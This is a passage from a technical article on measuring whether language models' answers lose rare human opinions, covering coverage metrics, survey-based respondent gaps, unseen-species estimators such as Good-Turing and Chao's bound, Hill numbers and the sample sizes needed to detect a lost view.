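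With k = 5, a person whose ball contains two model answers adds 0.4, and one whose ball contains five or more adds 1. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because some balls contain fewer than five model answers by chance. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculate the expected score when various fractions of a perfect model's answers are replaced with useless ones, and use the results to rescale the score. A calibrated score of 0.8 means that the model covers people's answers as well as a sample with 80 percent good answers and 20 percent useless ones.

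If the two samples are the same size, c/k roughly estimates the retained share q/p locally, and the average over people approximates one minus the total variation. Like total variation, Clipped Coverage therefore changes little when a rare view disappears.

Salvy and colleagues tested how Clipped Coverage responds to a missing class with pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The real and synthetic sets both contained images from eight classes. The researchers then added up to 2,500 pictures of trucks to the real set only. Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew, while a companion measure of realism stayed stable, as it should. However, the paper's percentages for the trucks conflict with its image counts, so the test does not establish how rare a class can be before the score fails to detect its loss.

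Clipped Coverage can also rise while a generator narrows its output, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that rare cases are preserved. In another test, the researchers restricted a generator of bedroom pictures to more typical images. Moderate restriction raised the score because common kinds of bedroom became better covered, but stronger restriction lowered it because many real pictures lost all coverage.

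Coverage of rare views is also harder to measure when the size of a person's ball depends on their neighbours. If k is 5 and only three people in the sample hold a view, their balls must extend to people with other views. Model answers that express those other views can then fall inside, making the rare view appear covered. Salvy and colleagues found an extreme case among 50,000 real images. Four unusual images, including a camouflaged cat and a toy ship on a stand, each had more than 10,000 generated images in their balls, while 48,373 of the real images had none. To avoid the problem with k = 5, the sample needs at least six people who hold the rarest view of interest. If 1 percent of people hold that view, this takes about 600 human answers on average.

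### Staying inside the human region without filling it

Using the same radius for everyone keeps the ball around an isolated person's answer from growing larger than the others. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) sets this radius to the median distance between a human answer and its 15th-nearest human neighbour. The balls around all the human answers form the human region. The in-boundary rate, a form of precision, is the fraction of model answers inside this region. Coverage, a form of recall, is the fraction of human answers that have a model answer within the radius.

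In an example from the paper, four people suggest uses for a rope: "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model's three ideas are lassoing cattle, creating a swing and using the rope as a lash. Two of them are inside the human region and cover three of the four human ideas, but none of the three is close to wearing the rope as a belt.

No finite sample covers everyone, so Yang and colleagues also measured how well a second, equally large group of people covered the first. They tested five open models at two temperatures on three tasks and averaged over 50 random splits of the human data.

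| Task | Models inside region | Models' coverage | People inside region | People's coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses for a rope | 94.4% | 35.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 97.7% | 38.6% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 96.6% | 46.7% | 89.9% | 88.5% |

The models' ideas fell inside the human region more often than other people's ideas did, but covered about half as much of it or less. At a temperature of 0.3, 99.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's rope ideas were inside the region, but they covered only 9.5 percent of the human ideas. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the models' average coverage on the rope task from 21 to 50 percent, while the share of ideas inside the region fell from 97 to 92 percent.

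Yang and colleagues sorted human answers into ten bands, from the most typical to the most unusual. Both people and models covered unusual answers less well than typical ones, but models fell further behind people in the more unusual bands. This resembles the loss of rare opinions, though the tasks call for creativity rather than opinions. Part of the gap in fan fiction may also come from differences in the material, because the models wrote complete short stories on request while the human texts came from a fan site.

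The size of the gap depends on the radius, so a coverage figure means little without the radius used. On the rope task, the models covered less than people at all three radii. Their coverage was 40 percent of people's at the standard radius, 21 percent when the radius was the 25th percentile of the neighbour distances, and 60 percent when it was the 75th.

Coverage also depends on what the embedding treats as similar. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of human texts and their nearest neighbours. For rope uses, they judged 77 percent of covered human–model pairs clearly similar, compared with 23 percent of uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they judged that only 32 percent of covered pairs had clearly similar events and 52 percent had clearly similar themes.

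Opinions must match in stance as well as topic. "Vaccines should be compulsory" and "vaccines should not be compulsory" have the same topic and nearly the same words. If an embedding placed them close together, a model that expressed only one of them would be counted as covering both. A researcher should check that opposing statements lie farther apart than the measure's radius before using it on opinions.

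### The respondent coverage gap

A researcher can compare two people's questionnaire answers question by question, without an embedding. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat each person's answers to 100 questions as one point. For ordered answers, the distance on a question is the difference between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. For unordered answers, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The distance between two people is the average over the questions that both answered.

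The method then finds the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent. The 95th percentile of these distances shows how far away the simulated respondents are from the people they match poorly. To put this number in context, it is divided by the same quantity among people:

respondent coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from people to the nearest simulated respondent) ÷ (95th percentile of distances from people to the nearest other person).

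A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents come as close to people as another human sample would. The off-support ratio reverses the direction of the distance in the numerator, so it measures how far simulated respondents are from the nearest real person.

Kumagae and Kaneko used US respondents from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each test compared 100 members of a demographic group, such as women in their thirties, with 100 simulated members. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. The tests covered 730 groups from the World Values Survey and 603 from the ANES.

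The study also included three statistical generators fitted to the human answers. Independent sampling draws the answer to each question separately, using the share of people who gave each answer. A latent class model assigns each simulated respondent to one of two types, then draws answers from that type's shares. A Gaussian copula keeps the human shares for each question and also models how the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

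| Source of respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap after correcting answer shares | Off-support ratio | Gap, ANES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 0.994 | 1.370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 0.840 | 1.353 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 0.992 | 1.347 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 0.793 | 1.332 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.013 | 1.346 |
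| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 0.722 | 1.277 |
| Independent sampling | 1.158 | – | 0.989 | 1.250 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | – | 0.959 | 1.143 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | – | 0.946 | 1.091 |
| Another human sample | 1.001 | – | 1.001 | 1.000 |

The third and fourth columns refer to the World Values Survey. All six language models did worse than independent sampling, which ignores any connection between answers. Llama 3.3 had the largest gap on that survey and the lowest off-support ratio. Its simulated respondents were close to some real people, but other real people had no simulated respondent near them.

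The statistical generators had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were tested on. In a check on the larger groups, fitting them to different people raised the copula's gap on the World Values Survey from 1.047 to 1.088 and independent sampling's gap from 1.156 to 1.165. All six language models still had larger gaps, of at least 1.186. On ANES, Llama 3.3 and independent sampling had nearly equal gaps.

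### How matching answer shares can lose a combination

Independent sampling gets the shares for each question right, apart from chance variation, but can still miss combinations of answers. Suppose a survey has ten yes-or-no questions, and 10 percent of people say yes to each. Half of those yes answers come from the 5 percent of people who say yes to everything. The other half come from the remaining 95 percent, who say yes to any one question about 5 percent of the time.

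A generator that draws each answer independently can match the share of people who say yes to each of ten questions and still lose the bloc who say yes to all ten. If that share is 10 percent for every question, the chance that a simulated respondent says yes to all ten is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. In a sample of 100, the respondent closest to the bloc would typically say yes to only about four questions.

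The survey results show the same problem. When Kumagae and Kaneko changed the models' answers to match the human shares on each question, the gaps on the World Values Survey fell to between 1.126 and 1.150, slightly better than independent sampling but worse than the copula. After this correction, the models' average Jensen-Shannon distance per question was lower than the copula's, so a comparison of shares alone would have ranked the models above the copula.

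Some measures of how answers go together also miss the loss. Williams and colleagues' score compares correlations between questions. On the World Values Survey, independent sampling scored 0.994, while two halves of the human data scored 0.995. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among members of the same demographic group leaves this score unchanged. The score measures how answers vary together across groups, so it does not capture which answers belong to the same person.

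Drawing more simulated respondents reduces the gap, because a larger sample is more likely to include someone close to any given person. Scores are therefore comparable only at similar sample sizes, as with opinion coverage. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, independent sampling reached 1.003, but the three open models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13. Showing the models all of a respondent's earlier answers reduced the gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey, but never to the copula's level.

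### People beyond the 95th percentile

The 95th percentile keeps a few eccentric or careless respondents from determining the result, but it can also exclude the people whose views are rarest. If four people out of 100 hold a combination of opinions that a model never produces, the 95th percentile will not exceed the largest distance among the other 96, however large the distances of those four.

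Lower percentiles leave out even more people. At the median, Gemma 4, Gemini Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 had smaller gaps than independent sampling on the World Values Survey, because their answers were close to those of typical people. From the 90th percentile up to the maximum, all six models had larger gaps than independent sampling, so the main result does not depend on ignoring the last 5 percent. But the maximum in each sample depends on one person, who may have filled in the questionnaire at random.

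The gap also barely changes when a model stops giving one rare answer. When two people have answered all 100 questions, changing one answer alters the distance between them by at most 0.01. If a model stopped saying "not at all" to a question about vaccines, nobody's distance to the nearest simulated respondent would grow by more than 0.01. Support recall and the smallest retained share detect such a loss much more easily.

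Splitting the population into demographic groups helps when a rare view is common within one of them, but Kumagae and Kaneko required at least 100 human respondents per group, which is 3.9 percent of their World Values Survey sample. If the survey reached enough members of a smaller community, a researcher can calculate the distances for those members alone and compare them with the distances between those members and other people.

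## Estimating the opinions that a sample of model answers missed

If no model answer is close to a survey respondent's, the model may never express that person's view, or the researcher may have stopped sampling too soon. Ecologists face the same uncertainty when they trap insects for a week and want to know how many species they missed. Their estimators use the species that were caught only once or twice. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) applies one of these estimators to music. They also work for opinions, once a researcher has decided which answers express the same view.

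### The chance that the next answer is new

A singleton is an opinion that appears exactly once in a sample, and a doubleton is one that appears exactly twice. Suppose a researcher collects 200 independent free-text answers from a model and codes each one for the opinion it expresses. Of the 14 opinions in the sample, six are singletons, two are doubletons, and the other six account for the remaining 190 answers.

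The missing mass is the probability that the model's next answer expresses an opinion not yet in the sample. To estimate it, set aside one of the 200 answers at random and compare it with the other 199. It expresses a new opinion only if it is a singleton, and the chance of picking a singleton is 6/200, or 3 percent. The order of independent answers doesn't matter, so the answer set aside is a fair stand-in for the next one. With f₁ singletons among n answers,

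missing mass ≈ f₁/n.

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of opinions that appear exactly once in n answers. An opinion with model share q appears exactly once with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1), so the expected value of f₁/n is Σ q(1 − q)^(n−1). This sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 answers, which is slightly higher than after n. *On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) derives the same formula from the average number of new species that the last individual in a sample adds.

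Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang compare several ways to calculate its margin of error in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). The usual standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of opinions that appear exactly twice. Here it is 1.6 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to about 6 percent, so the sample may have missed almost nothing or twice as much as estimated.

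When a sample has no singletons or doubletons, this interval shrinks to zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. For such samples, Chang and colleagues recommend an interval based on the Poisson distribution. For 200 answers, it runs from 0 to 1.8 percent.

### A minimum number of unseen opinions

A missing mass of 3 percent might consist of a few opinions or hundreds. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on their number:

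unseen opinions ≥ f₁²/(2f₂).

In the example this is 36/4 = 9, so the model has at least about 23 opinions, 14 of them in the sample. The bound strictly applies to the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons, but a researcher has only the observed numbers, so the estimate can be too high by chance.

The preprint *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* gives a short derivation. Let λ = nq be the number of times an opinion should appear in n answers. For rare opinions, the probabilities of appearing zero, one and two times are close to e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and ½λ²e^(−λ). Summing each over all opinions gives the expected numbers of unseen opinions, singletons and doubletons. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then says that

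(Σ e^(−λ)) × (Σ ½λ²e^(−λ)) ≥ ½ (Σ λe^(−λ))².

The expected number of unseen opinions times the expected number of doubletons (opinions that appear exactly twice in the sample) is at least half the square of the expected number of singletons (opinions that appear exactly once). Dividing both sides by the expected number of doubletons gives a lower bound on the expected number of unseen opinions.

The bound is close to the truth when all the rare opinions are about equally common. If a model has 18 rare opinions and gives each of them once in 300 answers, a sample of 200 should contain about six of them once and two of them twice, and miss nine. But the same counts could come from a model that has 300 rare opinions and gives each once in 10,000 answers. The sample should contain about six of these once and miss the other 294, and the two opinions that appear twice could be more common ones.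 *The Rest is Silence* describes the bound's major advantage as needing no assumption about how common the various opinions are, but the bound gives only a minimum.

The bound is also sensitive to the number of doubletons when there are few of them. With one doubleton instead of two, the bound would be 18, and with three it would be 6. With none, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers use f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 instead, which gives 15.

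A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts that tn more answers will add tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − ⋯ new opinions, where f₃ is the number of opinions seen three times. If the six common opinions each appeared at least ten times, another 100 answers (t = 0.5) should add about 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 opinions. The estimate becomes unstable when t exceeds 1, so it is little use for predicting how many new opinions 10,000 more answers would add.

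### Complete coverage from a model that has dropped a view

Sample coverage is one minus the missing mass, or 97 percent in the example. It describes how well the sample represents the model, and the calculation uses no information about people.

In 200 of Model B's answers, "completely", "a lot" and "somewhat" would each appear dozens of times, with no singletons, so the estimated sample coverage would be 100 percent. That figure is correct, because B's next answer is certain to be one of those three. But 6 percent of people hold views that never appear in B's answers. Model C gives "not at all" in 1 percent of its answers, so there is a 27 percent chance that this answer appears exactly once in 200, which would put C's estimated coverage at 99.5 percent. In that case, B would have higher estimated coverage than C, even though B lost two opinions and C kept all five.

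These estimators can show whether a view may be absent because too few answers were sampled. If the missing mass is 3 percent, an absent view could still have a model share of up to 3 percent. If the missing mass is close to zero, further answers under the same prompt and decoding setting are unlikely to express new views. In either case, showing that people hold the absent view requires a human reference such as a survey.

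*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses these methods to estimate how much of a model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its sampled outputs. This requires no human reference. For opinions, such an estimate would cover only those the model could still produce.

Researchers have the same problem with neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw from a distribution that can be written as a formula but is hard to sample. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a sampler that reproduced only one of the eight clusters in its target. A standard quality score computed from the sampler's own draws was about 0.99 out of 1, even though the sampler missed 87 percent of the target. Xu detected the failure by using the formula for the target, much as researchers could use a survey to detect missing opinions.

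### Hill numbers

Chao's bound concerns how many opinions a model has. Hill numbers also take account of how evenly its answers are spread over them. The Hill number of order a is

(Σ qᵃ)^(1/(1−a)),

where the sum covers the opinions that the model expresses. A Hill number of 3 means that the answers are as diverse as those of a model that gives three opinions equally often.

At order 0, every opinion with a positive share adds 1 to the sum, so the Hill number is the number of opinions. The formula is undefined at order 1, but as the order approaches 1, the Hill number approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy. At order 2, the sum is the probability that two random answers match, and the Hill number is one divided by that probability. Two people chosen at random give the same answer to the vaccine question 36.2 percent of the time, so its Hill number of order 2 is 1/0.362, or 2.76.

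| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 5 | 3.25 | 2.76 |
| B | 3 | 2.80 | 2.63 |
| B with stray answers | 5 | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| C | 5 | 3.25 | 2.76 |
| Uniform random | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reversed | 5 | 3.25 | 2.76 |

Hill numbers of higher order are less sensitive to rare views. When B loses its two distrustful answers, the Hill number falls by 40 percent at order 0, 14 percent at order 1 and 5 percent at order 2. At order 2, "not at all" adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squared proportions, which is 0.362.

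Like entropy, Hill numbers measure variety and ignore which opinion has which share, so they are the same for people, C and the model that reverses the human shares. The model that answers at random scores higher than people at orders 1 and 2, so a higher Hill number doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, recommend plotting the Hill number against its order. If one source's curve lies above another's throughout, that source is more diverse at every order. If the curves cross, which source is more diverse depends on the order. The curves cross for the public and the model with shares of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent, which has the higher entropy. The model's Hill number is 4 at order 0, below the public's 5, but it is higher than the public's at order 1 (3.60) and order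 2 (3.33).

The order that responds most to a lost opinion is also the hardest to estimate. Order 0, the number of opinions in a sample, depends heavily on the sample's size. Order 1 depends on it moderately and order 2 only weakly, because order 2 mainly reflects common opinions, which appear in almost any sample.

### Comparison at equal sample coverage

Counting the distinct opinions in equal numbers of answers from two models understates the difference in their diversity. Suppose one model gives 10 opinions equally often and another gives 100 equally often. In 50 answers each, the first should show nearly all of its 10 opinions and the second about 39 of its 100. The second model would then appear about four times as diverse as the first, although it gives ten times as many opinions.

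Ecologists avoid this problem by comparing samples that are equally complete, a method called coverage-based rarefaction. The 50 answers from the more diverse model have a sample coverage of about 40 percent. The other model reaches that level after about five answers, which should contain about four opinions. Comparing 39 opinions with 4 gives the true ratio of roughly ten. In practice, researchers estimate each sample's coverage from its singletons and doubletons, then randomly discard answers from the more complete samples until all have the same coverage.

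Shimadzu shows that comparisons at equal size and at equal coverage measure different aspects of change in a community, so they can lead to contradictory conclusions. Discarding answers also makes the comparison less informative about rare views. At 40 percent coverage, opinions that account for 60 percent of a model's answers are absent from the sample. Detecting lost minority views therefore requires coverage that is high as well as equal across samples.

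### The diversity of claims from 27 models

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest application of this method to language models. It tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as free speech, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, every model answered 200 differently worded requests, once from memory and once with retrieved web pages. Another language model split the resulting 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims.

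A claim joined a group if a model judged that the claim and at least one member of the group implied each other. This avoided a problem with embeddings, which can place opposing statements close together. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added had an embedding similarity of 0.94 out of 1.

Wright and colleagues then reduced the samples for each topic to equal coverage and computed the Hill number of order 1. Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, with an average diversity equivalent to 2,621 equally common claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. Models working from memory averaged 940, and adding retrieved web pages raised the score by about 657. Compared with medium models, small models scored about 219 higher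 and large models about 186 lower.

These numbers are a poor measure of rare views. At order 1, they depend mostly on common claims, and reducing every sample to the lowest coverage removes many rare claims. The study also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which can eliminate rare wordings before any claims are counted. Each response contained about 40 claims on average, so the claims were not independent draws. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews a version of the bound that suits long answers better because it uses records of which species appeared on which occasion. Each answer would count as one occasion, and a singleton would be an opinion that appears in only one answer.

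Variety also doesn't show whose views a model expresses. To study that, Wright and colleagues used Wikipedia as an outside reference, matching the models' claims to articles in English and in local languages. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none.

### Few answers and false singletons

Many studies draw only about ten answers per question. Even if a model gave each opinion on the vaccine question exactly as often as people do, a sample of ten answers would miss an average of 1.75 of the five opinions.

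McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this problem for semantic entropy, the entropy of the different meanings in a model's answers, which researchers use to detect likely errors. They found that the usual calculation underestimates semantic entropy because it ignores unseen meanings. One correction divides the number of meanings seen, k, by the estimated sample coverage. This gives kn/(n − f₁) for n answers, of which f₁ have a meaning that no other answer shares. The estimate is undefined when every answer has a different meaning, and it equals k when every meaning appears more than once. Their hybrid method therefore takes the larger of this estimate and a second one based on how strongly the answers imply one another, and uses only the second when every answer has a different meaning.

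The hybrid was tested on five models and four sets of questions, using ten answers per question. The reference was the entropy calculated from 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. Entropy adjusted with the hybrid had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma 3 on biomedical questions, the adjustment reduced the error from 1.79 to 0.69.

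But an entropy estimate can be accurate without an accurate count of rare meanings. In the 200-answer example, kn/(n − f₁) is 14.4, which implies less than one unseen opinion, while Chao's bound is nine unseen opinions. The formula uses sample coverage as the fraction of opinions seen, but Good-Turing estimates the fraction of the model's answers that express opinions already seen. The two fractions are equal only when all opinions are equally common.

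With very few answers, a singleton need not be rare. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model names an oil-producing ally of the United States 15 times. The answers form six groups, one with eight answers, two with two each and three with one each. The Good-Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20 percent, close to the example's assumed true value of 21 percent. But the three singletons have assumed probabilities of 15, 14 and 13 percent under the model, so a few different draws could easily have changed the estimate.

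Vipulanandan and colleagues call such an estimate fragile. They measure fragility by dividing the singletons' total probability by that of all observed groups, which gives 0.42/0.79 = 0.53 here. Their correction moves more fragile estimates further towards 50 percent, which represents complete uncertainty. In the example, the estimate moves only from 20.0 to 20.4 percent, a tiny change compared with the 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 55 percent calculated from the standard error given earlier. Across 360 experiments with artificial distributions and word counts, the corrected estimators helped most with small samples that had many singletons. On the artificial distributions, however, the corrected estimator of missing mass did about as well as plain Good-Turing. When there are no singletons, the correction leaves the estimate at zero, so it can't reveal a view that the model has dropped.

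Errors in grouping answers also distort the estimates. If a researcher doesn't recognise an unusual paraphrase of a common opinion, the paraphrase becomes a false singleton. The table shows how a single grouping error changes the estimates for the 200 answers.

| Coding | Singletons | Doubletons | Missing mass | Minimum unseen opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 6 | 2 | 3% | 9 |
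| One paraphrase of a common opinion split off | 7 | 2 | 3.5% | 12 |
| One doubleton split into two singletons | 8 | 1 | 4% | 32 |
| Two singletons wrongly merged | 4 | 3 | 2% | 3 |

In the study by Wright and colleagues, an automated check found that 13.8 percent of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in an existing group. OvertonBench's 11 one-person viewpoints on gay conversion therapy may also reflect grouping errors. If all 11 are distinct viewpoints, 11 singletons among about 60 people give an estimated missing mass of 18 percent and at least 54 further viewpoints.

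Biologists also face this problem, because a misread genetic sequence looks like a new species. In one sample of viruses from pig faeces, 8,025 of 8,833 apparent species were singletons, and Chao's bound put the total at 62,057. Chiu and Chao ignored the observed singletons and estimated their true number from the species seen two, three and four times. They estimated 2,831 singletons and a total of 10,261 species. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* applied the same correction to insects, but adapted it because it could produce negative numbers when data were sparse. A few hundred model answers will usually be too sparse as well. For example, the formula is undefined when there are only two doubletons and no opinions seen three or four times.

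Deleting singletons, the opinions that appear only once in the sample, as noise is no solution because the estimated missing mass will then always be zero. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, DADA2, a program that cleans genetic sequences, removes singletons, while another program, Deblur, keeps them.

Even without coding errors, missing mass depends, like opinion coverage, on how finely the researcher divides opinions. A researcher who codes "distrusts vaccines" as one opinion will get a lower missing mass than one who separates distrust of manufacturers from distrust of government. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found a similar effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, which used related estimates to measure how much of a sensor's working conditions its training data covered poorly. That share rose when they split 14 physical activities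 into 78 categories by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement.

### A search with no singletons that had missed half the modes

Good-Turing assumes that draws are independent and that the chance of seeing an opinion equals its model share. Xu shows how it can mislead when these assumptions fail. Xu searched the target formula for its peaks, or modes, to find out what a neural sampler had missed. Each climb started at a random point and ended at a nearby peak. As one sign that the search was complete, Xu checked how much of the discovered probability belonged to modes that only one climb had reached.

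On a target with eight modes, 32 climbs found only four. Each of the four was found more than once, so checking for singletons (modes found exactly once) did not reveal the problem, but the resulting estimate of the sampler's missing mass was wrong by 29 percentage points.

The singletons in Xu's search could indicate only how likely another climb was to find a new mode, not how much probability the undiscovered modes held. This is because a climb's chance of reaching a mode depends on how much of the surrounding space slopes towards it, rather than on how much probability the mode holds. A mode with 10 percent of the target's probability might attract only 1 percent of climbs, in which case 32 climbs would miss it 72 percent of the time. By contrast, 32 independent answers from a language model have only a 3 percent chance of missing an opinion with a model share of 10 percent.

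To estimate the missing mass of a model's ordinary answers from singletons, a researcher has to draw independent answers under the prompt and decoding setting that users will encounter. Singletons do not provide this estimate if the researcher collects opinions by asking the model to list every view it can think of, or by steering it with a different persona each time.

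## How many samples are needed to detect a loss

Singletons help estimate the total share of the opinions a sample missed. A researcher who already knows from a survey which opinion might be missing can test for it directly, with simpler arithmetic.

### The zero-count test

If a model gives an opinion with probability p in each answer, the chance that n independent answers all leave it out is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

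In the vaccine example, 1 percent of people answer "not at all". If a model gave that answer equally often, the chance of not seeing it in 299 answers would be slightly less than 5 percent. A researcher who collects 299 answers with no "not at all" among them can therefore reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that the model gives that answer at least 1 percent of the time.

Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

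n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The test takes 59 answers for a share of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

The 3 in the 3/n limit depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a collection meet a criterion. When its sample contains no match, the service uses 2.3/n as the upper limit at 90 percent confidence, because an interval from zero to zero would imply too much certainty. After 299 answers without a given opinion, the upper limit on its share of the model's answers is 0.8 percent at 90 percent confidence, 1.0 percent at 95 and 1.5 percent at 99.

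Finding no instance of the opinion in 299 answers does not show that it has disappeared. This would happen 22 percent of the time if the model's share were 0.5 percent, and 74 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent. To claim disappearance, the researcher has to use the stated floor in the formula instead of the human share. A floor of 0.1 percent requires 2,995 answers. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) turns this into a stopping rule. The researcher chooses a "practical zero" in advance and stops after the required number of misses in a row. The rule supports the claim that the share is below the chosen value, but not that it is zero.

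A small sample can make an ordinary result look like a collapse. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the empty-tail artifact and gives an example from its own experiment, which triggered tool failures at random. The experiment ran 30 batches of 50 trials at each of the three lowest failure rates (0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 percent). None of the 90 batches contained a failure, so the graph appeared to show an effect falling to zero. But even at the 0.1 percent rate, a batch of 50 has a 95 percent chance of containing no failures, and the expected number of failures across all 90 batches was only 2.4.

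### When part of the opinion remains

One "not at all" among 299 answers proves that the model can express the opinion, but the model may still express it in far fewer than 1 percent of its answers. Detecting a partial loss requires counting how often the opinion appears and checking whether that count is too low to be explained by chance.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent in the share of "not at all" answers. In 2,000 answers, a model that matched people would produce about 20 of them, and a model that had lost half of the opinion would produce about 10. If the researcher reports a loss whenever the count is 12 or lower, the test will give a false alarm for the matching model about 4 percent of the time and detect the loss in the other model about 80 percent of the time. The second figure is called the power of the test.

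The table gives the number of answers needed for about 80 percent power or more when the human share is 1 percent and the researcher accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Model share | Retained share | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | about 2,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.8 | about 14,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | about 59,000 |

The number of samples needed rises steeply as the loss gets smaller, because small losses are hard to distinguish from chance. A few hundred answers can be enough to detect that a rare opinion is gone or nearly gone, but confirming that a model gives the opinion almost as often as people do takes tens of thousands.

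When the opinion does appear, a confidence interval is more informative than a test. If 3 of 1,000 answers express the opinion, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small counts, runs from 0.10 to 0.88 percent. If the human share is 1 percent, the model has retained between about 0.1 and 0.9 of that share, so it has probably lost some of the opinion but perhaps not much.

### Many opinions and small surveys

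A large survey may have 1,000 rare answers across its questions, each given by 1 percent of people. If a researcher collects 299 answers per question from a model that gives each answer as often as people do, about 50 of the rare answers will be missing by chance, and the zero-count test would count all of them as losses.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent risk by the number of tests. With 1,000 answers to test, each is tested at the 0.005 percent level, which raises the required sample per question from 299 to 986. This is only about 3.3 times as many for a thousand times as many tests, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. The correction also works when the tests are not independent, as when several answers belong to the same question.

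So far the human share has been a known figure, but it usually comes from a survey with its own sampling error. Fisher's exact test allows for this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents hold a view and none of n model answers expresses it. If people and the model really had the same share, the 10 instances would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,000 + n answers. The chance that all 10 came from people is then roughly

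(1,000 / (1,000 + n))¹⁰.

This falls below 5 percent at about 350 model answers. With fewer respondents holding the view, the number rises quickly.

| Respondents holding the view (of 1,000) | Answers needed if the human share were exact | Answers needed with the survey's uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 299 | about 350 |
| 3 | 998 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 2,995 | 19,000 |

One respondent out of 1,000 is weak evidence that 0.1 percent of the public holds a view, since the true share could easily be a tenth of that. A larger survey helps more than a larger sample from the model. If 10 of 10,000 respondents hold the view, the human share is still 0.1 percent, but detecting a loss takes about 3,500 model answers instead of 19,000.

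### Noise in measured distances

Aggregate distances calculated from a sample also vary by chance. If a model matched people exactly on the vaccine question, the total variation measured from 100 answers would average about 0.064. Model B, which erased two opinions, has a true total variation of only 0.06. Its measured total variation would average about 0.10, so many samples from the two models would be hard to tell apart. Noise in total variation falls with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to 0.0065 takes about 10,000 answers.

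Jensen-Shannon works much better as a test on this question. Its noise is roughly proportional to the square of the chance differences. With 100 answers from a matching model, the divergence averages about 0.005 nats and exceeds about 0.013 nats in one sample out of 20. B's two erased opinions alone contribute 0.021 nats in every sample, so a test with its threshold at 0.013 nats would detect the loss in B every time with 100 answers.

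Pearson's chi-square test also works well when there are few options. Its statistic is n times the chi-square distance, and on a question with five options it must exceed 9.49 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The two erased opinions add 0.06n to the statistic whatever the model's other answers are, so the test always detects B once there are 159 answers. With 100 answers, it would detect B about half the time.

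If a model had lost only the answer "not at all", the zero-count test would need 299 samples to detect the loss. Jensen-Shannon would be certain to detect it with roughly 350 samples, and chi-square with about 950. Both can also find errors that the zero-count test cannot. For example, the chi-square test has roughly 80 percent power with about 60 samples against model C, which swapped the two most popular answers.

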